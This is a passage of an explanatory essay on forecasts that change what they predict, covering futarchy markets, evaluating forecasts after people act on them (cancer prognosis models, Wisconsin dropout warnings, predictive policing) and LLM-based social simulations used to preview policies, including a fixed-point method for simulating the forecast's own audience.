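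If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she had nothing to add about wind. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9. Her useful knowledge about solar therefore leads the company to choose it, even though it is the worse investment. With many traders, somebody may correct the false claim before the market closes, but that person also earns nothing if the company then rejects the option.

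### Whether prices show what a policy causes

The main dispute about decision markets in 2025 was over what their prices mean. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices show what tends to accompany a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes. For example, suppose a company's chair is deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Traders think a replacement would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the chair hates the chief executive enough to wreck the company. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true. Traders may therefore predict a lower share price if he is fired, even though firing him would itself raise the price.

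This is the hidden common cause from the discussion of conditional forecasts. An earlier blog post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), describes a society that makes the wrong decision under futarchy for this reason. Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that letting prices alone determine the decision doesn't solve the problem, even though the decision then reveals nothing about anyone's motives.

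Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bought the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, they should pay more for coin B. Someone who buys it for 90 cents will get $1 if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A instead, and she will get her 90 cents back.

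Bolton Bailey then ran this market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. The organiser revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close, and by the time the market closed, the prices favoured the right coin.

Dynomight responded with a version in which prices can be wrong right up to the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser closes the market and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B, so either is equally likely to happen first. A contract on coin B is cancelled only if the truth comes out first and the coin always lands tails. Its fair price is therefore the chance of heads divided by the chance that the trade stands:

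0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74.

Coin B trades at 74 cents and coin A at 60. If the market closes before the truth is known, the organiser flips the wrong coin. The error is small here, but a coin B with only a 45 percent chance of landing heads would still trade at about 62 cents, above coin A.

Hanson accepted that prices are badly biased in both versions. He called the flaw minor because it arises only when information comes out after traders set prices but before the decision. He recommended announcing the time of a decision just before making it, and letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade. Deciding at random also removes the bias. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

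A commenter on Dynomight's post offered another defence. Traders risk little by overpaying for an option that will probably be rejected, because they will get their money back, but they risk a loss if their own bid might cause the option to win. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the top-ranked option may still be the best. The argument is persuasive when no news can arrive between the bid and the decision. It doesn't work for the second coin market, where 74 cents is a fair price even for a trader who knows that coin B is currently winning.

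Hanson's answer is convincing for decisions with a fixed date, such as a central bank's interest-rate meeting, if the market can stay open until just before the announcement. His condition about inside information is harder for a government to meet. Advisers allowed to trade on a cabinet decision would have a reason to influence it for profit, and banning them from trading would bring back the problem of the company chair. In an emergency, news arrives constantly, and each new market would have to attract enough informed traders quickly.

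Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix the problem as long as low prices lead to cancelled trades. Traders who agree about what happens when a trade stands will pay the same price, even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. This is essentially Chen and colleagues' argument about policies with no chance of adoption. Dynomight still favours running more of these markets, but would treat their prices like any other observational statistics.

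Most of the recent practical experience comes from cryptocurrency projects. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism used conditional markets to rank 23 candidates for grants. It funded the five that traders expected to add the most to the value of assets held on a group of related networks. This setting is much easier than national policy because there is a single agreed measure and the stakes are small. But a high forecast for a project might mean only that it was already growing, unless traders also estimated how it would do without a grant.

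*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes this objection more general, arguing that traders can profit by betting on how well an organisation is doing regardless of its policies, while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies that result. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* adds that when a project chooses proposals by their expected effect on the price of its token, the people who write proposals can distort the prices in their favour. It concludes that markets can't run such a project unless human reviewers screen the proposals first.

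## Judging a forecast after people have acted on it

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare her forecasts with what happened. But once people have acted on a forecast, the result of that comparison depends on their reaction as well as her skill. A bad forecast can come true because people believed it, and acting on a good forecast can make it wrong.

### When a correct prediction counts as evidence

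Kopec (2011) shows in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that how much a correct prediction supports the theory behind it depends on how people reacted. He uses the likelihood ratio, the chance of the observed outcome if the theory is true divided by its chance if the theory is false. The outcome supports the theory if the ratio is above one, counts against it if the ratio is below one, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is one.

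In a case like Merton's bank, publishing a prediction of collapse is certain to cause a fatal run. The bank will collapse whether the theory behind the prediction is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is one.

The effect is less predictable when publishing a forecast only changes the probability of the outcome. Kopec imagines an election in which three voters, A, B and C, each flip a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. The table shows what a win for X would reveal about her theory if she keeps the prediction secret, and if she announces it and the voters react in one of three ways.

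| Reaction | X's chance if the theory is true | X's chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the prediction is secret | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| B votes for X | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| A votes first, and if A picks Y, B and C vote for X | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| A votes first, and if A picks X, B and C vote for X | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The theory starts with a 50 percent chance of being true. If the prediction was secret, a win for X raises that chance to 75 percent. After the three announcements, the same win would put it at 67, 43 or 80 percent. A failed prediction can be just as misleading. With the reaction in the third row, X can lose only if A voted for X, so a loss for X would prove the theory right even though the prediction failed.

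All three announcements are self-fulfilling, since they all make a win for X more likely. Knowing that a forecast was self-fulfilling therefore isn't enough to determine how much evidence its success provides. Kopec calls the examples highly unrealistic, and anyone who knew the voters' rule could work out the correct ratio and learn from the result as usual. In practice, though, evaluators rarely know the response function.

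### When the disaster does not happen

Cape Town's drought poses the same problem for a warning. Suppose the taps had a 90 percent chance of running dry without extra water saving and a 10 percent chance with it, if the city's model was right. If the model was too pessimistic, the chance was 10 percent either way. Once residents saved water, the taps were 90 percent likely to stay on whether or not the model was right, so their staying on is not evidence for or against it. If residents had not saved water, the same outcome would have been strong evidence against the model.

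Voters also have to judge a warning by what happened. If precautions prevent the disaster, voters remember the fines, closures or taxes but never see the disaster, so they may conclude that the official who warned them panicked, and may ignore her next warning. An official who expects this has a reason to warn too late or spend too little.

It is hard to tell how much this matters. An official who ignores a warning and then faces the disaster may lose her job, which gives her a strong incentive to prepare. But officials with short terms have a reason to underspend even if voters judge warnings perfectly, because the disaster may come after they leave office. The error can also go the other way. If a defence minister warns of an attack and builds up the army, a rival may arm in response, which makes her warning seem wise and further spending seem justified.

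Officials can protect themselves by warning of what will happen if nobody acts, although a flat prediction of disaster may frighten more people into acting. A government can borrow to pay for precautions, so that the future taxpayers who benefit from them bear more of the cost. Borrowing makes it easier to win support for prevention, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good warning from a bad one.

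### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also go on looking accurate while it does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, a cancer centre has given radiotherapy to all its dying patients, but now wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It uses its records to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours and would have helped them.

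Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 80 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive that long with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The new policy of withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC. If you pick one patient who survived and one who died at random, the AUC is the chance that the survivor had the better prediction, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Here the AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.75 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

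The opposite can happen when a heart clinic that previously treated nobody starts giving a drug to its high-risk patients. Suppose 100 patients have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10 percent risk, and the drug halves the first group's risk to 20 percent.

| | Cancer centre | Heart clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
| New policy | Treat patients with good prospects | Treat patients at high risk |
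| Result among 200 patients | Survivors fall from 130 to 110 | Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30 |
| AUC | Rises from 0.66 to 0.75 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the helpful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a hospital that starts by treating everyone or nobody, and then uses a model to treat only one of two groups. They prove that the model's AUC can't fall if the treatment never lowers survival and the hospital gives it to the patients with good prospects. The new policy still does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, because it takes a treatment that works away from the other group. If the hospital used to treat nobody, the policy gives some patients the treatment for the first time.

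Checking calibration would reveal the problem at the cancer centre, at least at first. The model predicts that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30 percent now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for choosing treatments. If its predictions match survival in each group both times, survival hasn't changed, so the hospital either kept the same treatments or made changes that didn't affect survival.

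That proof assumes the model stays the same. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new data, the model will correctly predict 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It will then be calibrated and performatively stable, but the centre will keep withholding a treatment that works.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to do badly. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUCs rose after deployment, even when the treatment worked about equally well for everyone. Their proofs don't cover hospitals that already treat some patients and not others. They also count only survival as a benefit, whereas a dying patient might reasonably prefer to avoid the side effects. A government could make the same mistake by funding job training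 only in towns where a model predicts that many trainees will find work.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A warning that a pupil will drop out is useful only if it helps prevent that outcome. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether such warnings do so. From 2012, Wisconsin used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk and recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first.

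The team had data on about 215,000 pupils who received predictions in eighth grade, at around age 13. Nearly 97 percent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

The predictions ranked pupils well but were too pessimistic, as they would be if the warnings had worked. Among white pupils with a predicted graduation chance of about 35 percent, about 80 percent graduated. But that gap is far larger than any effect the team estimated for the labels, so most of it was probably error in the model.

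To measure the effect of the high-risk label, the team compared pupils just on either side of its cut-off. A pupil was labelled high risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of error of about 3 points, was below 78.5 percent. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, in districts that looked at the predictions at least once a year, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate for moving from a low-risk to a moderate-risk label was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

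A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are consistent with no gain at all, and they provide little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, including those at greatest risk. Trials of similar systems elsewhere are not much more encouraging. In one trial of 73 schools, those that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year but no improvement on other measures, such as suspensions.

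If the labels had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools ignored them or tried to help and failed. The state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the predictions and didn't systematically record what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

More accurate predictions might not have helped either. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on information about schools and districts. The on-time graduation rate among the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk was 61 percent for the full model and 68 percent for the simpler one. They argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate equally. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Still, the comparison suggests that Wisconsin found it easier to identify pupils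 who needed help than to help them effectively.

### Do self-fulfilling forecasts hide their errors?

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts are especially dangerous because they produce "errors without error signals". They imagine three police captains who receive forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem right. A second keeps the same number of officers in each area and soon notices that the forecasts are useless. A third moves officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Fewer officers record less crime there, and she also notices that the forecasts are wrong.

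The first captain trusts the software more each month, and its developers may use the inflated crime figures to train the next version. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. The developers can say they only predicted crime, and the captain can say she only sent officers where she expected to need them. King and Mertens think that organisations make this worse by separating the people who build models from the people who use them.

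The argument is strongest for vague forecasts. Suppose every area records 10 crimes a week and extra patrols raise that to 14. A forecast of "high crime" then looks correct, but a forecast of 20 crimes is visibly wrong. An error disappears completely only if the forecast is a fixed point. In the fuel shortage example, people's reaction hid only half of a two-point error. The captain could also check a measure that depends less on patrols, such as insurance claims for burglary.

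King and Mertens are too optimistic in expecting self-defeating forecasts to alert people to mistakes. The third captain would have recorded little crime in the hotspots even if the software had been excellent. She learns that something is wrong but not what, so she might throw away a good model. Cape Town's voters could likewise dismiss a good warning.

King and Mertens accept that a control group can expose a self-fulfilling forecast, but say that people often need to act before anyone can run a proper study. Wisconsin's system is a partial counterexample, because researchers could use its cut-off to estimate the effect years later without a planned trial. Even so, the first large evaluation of its effect on graduation appeared more than a decade after its launch, though some delay was unavoidable because eighth-graders take four or five years to graduate. King and Mertens don't measure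 how often errors stay hidden in practice, but their worry about responsibility fits a system whose managers tracked its predictions more carefully than schools' use of them.

### Better ways to evaluate

An evaluator first has to decide whether to compare a forecast with what happened or with what would have happened if no one had read it. In the water shortage example, a forecaster who publishes 70 percent has a worse record than one who publishes the fixed point of 60 percent, but she was right about the risk had no one read her forecast, and she prevented more shortages.

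Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for what would happen with the forecast and what would happen without it. The difference between the two is the forecast's effect. Evaluators see only one outcome and have to estimate the other. For a national decision, this framework defines the effect precisely but doesn't supply the missing outcome.

Withholding a forecast at random is the most reliable way to estimate the effect of showing it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which only some doctors, chosen at random, can see a model's predictions. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether access to the model helps. If the evaluators keep the hidden predictions, they can also check how well these match the outcomes of patients whose doctors couldn't see them.

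Such trials need many cases. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in graduation from 70 to 75 percent requires about 1,250 pupils in each group, and more if the trial assigns whole schools. A country's one-time decision on whether to lock down provides only one case. Regional trials could measure how local officials use a forecast, but they would miss effects that depend on the whole country hearing it.

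**Forecasting only a short time ahead** limits how much policy can change the outcome. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined the work of many teams, predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* notes that near-term forecasts can help with operational planning. Evaluators also soon know whether such forecasts were right. But the public can react faster than a government, as Geneva's voters did after close polls. A good record at two weeks also doesn't show that a forecaster can predict a lockdown's effects over six months.

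Grading scenarios only where their assumptions came true lets evaluators assess longer projections. The most thorough attempt is Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. In each round of this hub, which was separate from the Forecast Hub, four to nine teams projected the epidemic for 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. These typically combined different assumptions about vaccination, restrictions or new variants.

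A projection can miss because its scenario didn't happen or because the models were wrong. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues dropped every week after an unexpected variant had become dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. From the rest they kept the scenarios that came closest to actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 31 percent of the original combinations of scenario and week.

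Even there, the teams were overconfident. The hub's combined 95 percent intervals contained the actual numbers only about 79 percent of the time, and the typical single model's intervals did so about 40 percent of the time. Officials could therefore treat the next set of intervals as too narrow.

The method is less useful for choosing between policies. In three rounds, the scenarios differed in their assumptions about restrictions such as distancing, but Howerton and colleagues couldn't assess how close those assumptions came to reality. These scenarios matter most to a government considering a lockdown. Officials may also work hardest to avoid the worst scenario, and if they succeed, nobody can grade the projections for it. The hub also published its projections during the epidemic, so the grades don't separate a model's skill from the public's reaction to the projections.

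For a single national decision, an evaluator can still check the parts of a forecast that people's reactions couldn't have changed. In Cape Town these include rainfall and the flow of water into the dams. In an epidemic they include how fast cases were doubling before the forecast came out. If the forecaster recorded her assumptions in advance, mistakes in these parts would count against her even if the disaster never came. Getting them right wouldn't show that she had correctly predicted what would happen without a warning, since she could still have misjudged how people would behave.

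## AI simulations that leave out their own audience

An evaluator can measure people's reaction to a forecast only after they have read it. A simulation could let officials estimate that reaction beforehand, and language models have made such simulations cheap to build. Researchers and companies now give a model hundreds or thousands of short biographies and ask it how each person would respond to a new rule, price or announcement. This produces a preview, which is a simulated account of a policy's consequences that people see before they choose. A preview is a forecast, so it can change what it predicts, but the simulated people usually behave as if nobody had published it.

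### From simulated people to a summary for officials

Suppose a town council wants to know how many households would join a proposed district heating network, which would pipe hot water from one plant to many homes. An analyst writes a profile for each simulated resident, based on either survey answers, such as age and income, or a long interview about the person's life. A language model receives one profile at a time, along with the council's announcement, and answers in that person's role. In more elaborate versions, the simulated residents also exchange messages with their neighbours and reconsider. A program counts the answers and gives the council a summary, for example that 45 percent of households would join. The council can then change the price and run the simulation again.

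In 2024, Park and co-authors built simulated people from life-story interviews with 1,000 individuals and tested whether they could predict the interviewees' survey answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for local government in *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*. They interviewed 92 residents of one urban community for about two hours each and recorded their views on matters such as parking and who should pay for lifts. The best of 18 general-purpose models predicted about half of a resident's answers correctly, and a small model the team trained for the task got 51.6 percent at a fraction of the cost. Officials can use the small model to test a proposal, revise it and test it again. The team wants to predict how specific residents will react, because one strong objector can turn neighbours against a policy. But about half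 the predictions are wrong, so the system will often identify the wrong people.

Central banks have a different use for simulated people, since they can't see how markets will react to a statement until they have made it. Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, had a language model play 30 traders with different biases and attitudes to risk. The simulated traders read transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. The more they disagreed, the more real rates tended to move the next day, with a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation also held for conferences from January 2025 onwards, which the model hadn't seen in training. Collodel suggests that central banks could compare alternative wordings this way before publishing one. But the historical record contains only one wording of each announcement, so the correlation doesn't show that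 different wording would have calmed the market.

Companies sell similar simulations. The startup Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation to let firms survey AI "twins" of their customers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Another startup, Aaru, is worth nearly $1 billion and works for McDonald's and the accounting firm EY (Huxiu, 2026, *AI模拟赛道升温*). Clients can change a price or a policy and see how a simulated group responds. Aaru repeated a complex EY survey in one day and got closely matching results, but it wrongly predicted the 2024 US election. The industry has no common standard for measuring accuracy.

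*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the best-documented use inside a real organisation, 16 months of work with a university's emergency team. The researchers' first prototype simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The emergency team doubted that anyone could check it against real behaviour, so the researchers switched to the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch. A version with 3,000 simulated people showed where crowds would jam in a severe-weather evacuation. The emergency team used recordings of this simulation to train the volunteers who would direct the crowd at the May 2025 ceremony.

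Watching that ceremony showed that the simulation had left out relatives and friends, who made up more than half of those attending. The worst congestion formed where students went to find their families. The final version simulated nearly 13,000 people, including families. Staff thought its results for a routine exit matched their experience, and then used it to compare emergency plans. In the simulation, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of the crowd by 23 percent. The team adopted two changes to its procedures and training, and began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible.

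Nobody has tested the 23 percent figure in an emergency, and frightened people may behave differently from a crowd leaving a ceremony. The study's strength is that staff could check part of the simulation against an event they knew well. Li and colleagues think the approach suits recurring events like this one and is much harder to apply to problems like long-term climate adaptation, where officials have no routine event to check a simulation against.

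### Tests against real behaviour

A simulation used to preview a policy must correctly predict the effect of a change, which is harder than making simulated people sound real. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 30 tasks based on classic social-science experiments. Each task changes one thing, such as a penalty or what participants can see, and measures the effect on a group. The researchers first asked each model to predict the direction of the effect, then had it play all the participants and measured the effect in the simulated group.

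Each model's score was the share of its results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 when asked about the effect but only 0.45 when simulating it. Its simulations went the right way 66 percent of the time and the wrong way 21 percent, and showed no effect in the rest. The models did worst on tasks about networks and communication, where their average simulation score was 0.01. This is a bad sign for simulating how people react to a published forecast, because that reaction depends on communication.

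Small changes in wording can also affect a simulation's results more than the policy does. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time when the researchers described the players' character in a plain format, and 23 percent of the time when they described the same character in a more elaborate format.

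The same change of format moved cooperation by only 27 points on average against opponents that followed fixed rules, so interaction between the two players amplified the effect. Interaction also amplified it for two of the other three models, but weakened it for the third, from DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card to help researchers match their claims to the robustness tests they have run. Newer models may be steadier, but Zheng and colleagues found that rephrasing a general instruction moved GLM-5.3's simulation score anywhere from 0.22 to 0.59.

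Detailed records of real people don't necessarily fix these problems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with a 2017 panel that discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori in South Korea. Among panel members who chose a side, 57 percent were in favour at the start and 59 percent at the end. The researchers gave four models the survey records of people like those on the panel. Support among the simulated citizens ranged across the models from 29 to 70 percent at the start and from 31 to 49 percent after three rounds of debate. A government relying on any of the four models would have expected the panel to reject the reactors.

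### The missing audience

In these systems, simulated people respond to a proposal, an announcement or one another, but they don't see the preview. The university's simulation left out the fact that the real volunteers had watched recordings of it. The May 2025 ceremony also supplied the data for checking the next version. If the recordings changed how volunteers directed the crowd, those data already included an effect of the preview. Li and colleagues leave the question of whether such training changes what volunteers do for future work.

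Leaving out the audience is sometimes harmless. If only officials see a preview and they use it just to choose a policy, a separate forecast for each option is enough. An extra exit will let a crowd leave faster whether or not a simulation prompted officials to open it. The omission matters when the public reads the preview, or when the people who carry out the policy work differently because of the preview.

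The closest thing to a simulated audience comes from research on elections. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated voters choose among seven candidates, showed them the totals, as a poll would, and had them vote again. They measured the spread of votes by the effective number of candidates, which is 1 if everyone supports the same candidate and 7 if all seven tie. In contests for a single seat, seeing the totals cut this number from 4.6 to 1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.1, but only from 2.9 to 2.5 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

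The voters' instructions also mentioned that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted, which may have strengthened the effect. In one variant the researchers repeated the poll up to a fifth round. In another they shuffled the totals among the candidates, which is a good way to test how strongly voters follow a published number. But they compared the reactions with a theory of strategic voting, not with how real voters respond to polls. A poll of voters is also simpler than a preview of what a policy will do.

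Some simulations include officials. Onami and colleagues mention an earlier one in which a language model sets tax rates and inflation targets. The model responds to simulated economic conditions and shocks, not to a preview of its next decision. As of December 2026, no published policy preview appears to show its forecast to its simulated public or officials and then recalculate the result.

### Announcing the preview inside the simulation

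In principle, the missing audience is easy to add. The analyst first runs the simulation to estimate the outcome when residents see no preview. She then runs it again with fresh copies of the simulated residents and includes that estimate in the council's announcement. If the result differs from the number she announced, she announces the new result to another fresh set of residents, and repeats this until the number stops changing. That number is a fixed point of the simulation. Each run needs fresh copies because real residents will see one preview rather than a series of corrections.

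The simulation also needs rules for who reads the preview, who believes it and who only hears about it from a neighbour. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that such rules about information can affect the outcome more than anything the simulated people say to one another, and that developers often leave them unstated.

In the heating example, suppose each household pays less if more of its neighbours join, so people are keener to join if they expect others to. If the council announces that a share *p* will join, the share that does join is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Without a preview, households guess that 30 percent will join, and 45 percent do. If the council publishes a preview of 45 percent, 52.5 percent join, which is 7.5 points more than predicted. The preview is accurate only if the council publishes 60 percent, in which case 60 percent join.

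Now suppose the simulation includes the audience but exaggerates its reaction. It correctly shows 45 percent joining without a preview, but its slope is 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the simulated share is

0.45 + 0.6(*p* − 0.3) = 0.27 + 0.6*p*.

Successive runs give 45, 54, 59.4 and 62.6 percent, and eventually settle at 67.5. The council publishes that final figure, but 63.75 percent of households join, so the preview is 3.75 points too high. Including the audience halved the error, even though the simulated reaction was a fifth too strong.

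A larger mistake about the reaction can make the preview less accurate than if the analyst had ignored the audience. With a slope of 0.7, the simulation would settle at 80 percent, but 70 percent of households would join. If the simulation had the direction wrong, with a slope of −0.5, it would settle at 40 percent, and 50 percent would join. Both previews miss by 10 points, which is more than the miss from ignoring the audience. This is a real risk because even the best model in the tests by Zheng and colleagues simulated effects in the wrong direction a fifth of the time.

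The analyst also has to decide when the number has stopped changing. Language models give different answers from run to run, so she needs to average several runs for each announcement. A steep slope makes this harder, because the number approaches its limit in small steps that are easy to mistake for noise. It may be better to announce a different number, such as 20, 50 or 80 percent, to each of several separate sets of simulated residents and plot the results. The plot would show how strong the reaction is and whether there are several fixed points, whereas repeated runs from one starting point lead to at most one.

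Officials are harder to include because they may change their decision when the forecast crosses a threshold, and the runs could then alternate between two answers forever. The analyst can avoid this by making a separate preview for each policy that includes the public's reaction.

### Why accuracy is easiest where influence is greatest

In a second hypothetical town, households care much more about what their neighbours do. If the council announces *p*, the share that joins is 0.06 + 0.9*p*. Without a preview, households again guess that 30 percent will join, and 33 percent do. The analyst's simulation correctly predicts that 33 percent but has a slope of 0.92 instead of 0.9. Like the first town's simulation, it settles at 67.5 percent.

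| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slope in the simulation | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Households that join without a preview | 45% | 33% |
| Published preview | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Households that join after the preview | 63.75% | 66.75% |
| Error of the preview | 3.75 points | 0.75 points |
| Effect of the preview on the result | 18.75 points | 33.75 points |

By the usual standard the second preview is much better, since it misses by less than a point. But it also had far more influence, doubling the number of households that joined. The two go together because of the formula

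outcome − forecast = (1 − slope) × (fixed point − forecast).

With a slope of 0.9, the error is only a tenth of the forecast's distance from the fixed point. If the second council had announced 90 percent, 87 percent of households would have joined.

The second analyst's more precise estimate of the slope wasn't the main reason for her success. With any slope from 0.8 to 0.95, her simulation would have settled between 45 and 90 percent, and the actual result would have been within 3 points of whatever she published. A choice as minor as the format of the residents' profiles could therefore decide whether half the town joins or nearly all of it, and the preview would look accurate either way.

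A simulation that left out the audience would also have seemed accurate in the second town. If the council had published 33 percent, the share of households that would join if no one read a forecast, 35.7 percent would have joined. The council might have concluded that the simulation worked and that the town had little interest in the network, although twice as many households would have joined after a more optimistic forecast.

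A company that sells previews could build an excellent record in markets where customers follow one another, because publishing a prediction there can help make it come true. Buyers should therefore ask for both the record and an estimate of how much the outcome changes with the published number. Scoring the simulation only on previews that nobody reads, as with a counterfactual oracle, would remove the reward for influence, but it wouldn't test whether the simulation correctly predicts how the outcome changes with the published number.

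### Whether simulated people react to forecasts as real people do

Checking each simulated person's behaviour separately may not reveal a mistake in the slope. Zheng and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats her choice. The second player, who is either human or simulated, repeats his own choice if he can't see hers, so they match half the time. If he can see hers, the human copies it and they always match, but the simulated player chooses the opposite and they never match. In every round, the human and the simulated player each choose 1 half the time. A researcher who compared only those frequencies would find perfect agreement, even though seeing the first player's choice makes the human more likely to match her and the simulated player less likely to.

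Language models also seem to have trouble with self-fulfilling expectations. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025) describes a game in which joining a group is worth more if others join. When others' participation mattered only a little, the agents' expectations moved towards the number of participants that theory predicts, but when it mattered a lot, they kept expecting too many, even after seeing earlier results. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) likewise finds that past results change agents' expectations without making them self-fulfilling. Both studies compare agents with theory rather than with real people, who might also be too optimistic. But the second town's example shows that errors matter most when people depend heavily on one another.

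Simulated people may also be too similar to one another. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much behaviour varied. Most of the studies that checked found less variety than among real people.

Too little variety among simulated households could create a false tipping point. Suppose each household joins if the announced participation rate is above its threshold. If real thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, announcing 55 percent instead of 45 brings in another 10 percent of households. If simulated thresholds are spread evenly from 40 to 60 percent, the same change brings in another 50 percent. The simulation could therefore be accurate when households see no forecast and still greatly exaggerate their reaction to one.

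A better test would be to simulate experiments in which researchers showed real people different forecasts, such as the voting game by Westwood and colleagues. If a simulation can't reproduce the players' reactions, there is little reason to trust its prediction of how a town will respond to a preview. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the study may be in the model's training data, so newer or unpublished experiments would be more useful.

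### Exploring possibilities instead of predicting

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask simulations for accurate predictions. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that officials should use them to explore what could happen and why. She draws on Steve Bankes, who in 1993 distinguished between combining established knowledge into a single model that stands in for the real system and running many plausible models to see how the conclusions change with the assumptions. Chen also cites Joshua Epstein, who listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, such as explaining a pattern or training people.

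A standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. It showed that mild preferences are enough to produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model is useful because it shows how this pattern can arise, so it does not need to predict where a particular family will live.

Chen thinks language models make this kind of use harder. In older simulations, users could see and adjust the rules. With a language model, they describe a scenario and get a fluent answer, which encourages them to judge whether that answer is right instead of comparing many runs. She argues that better accuracy won't solve this, because for many policy problems, people disagree about what the problem is and nobody can know the right answer in advance.

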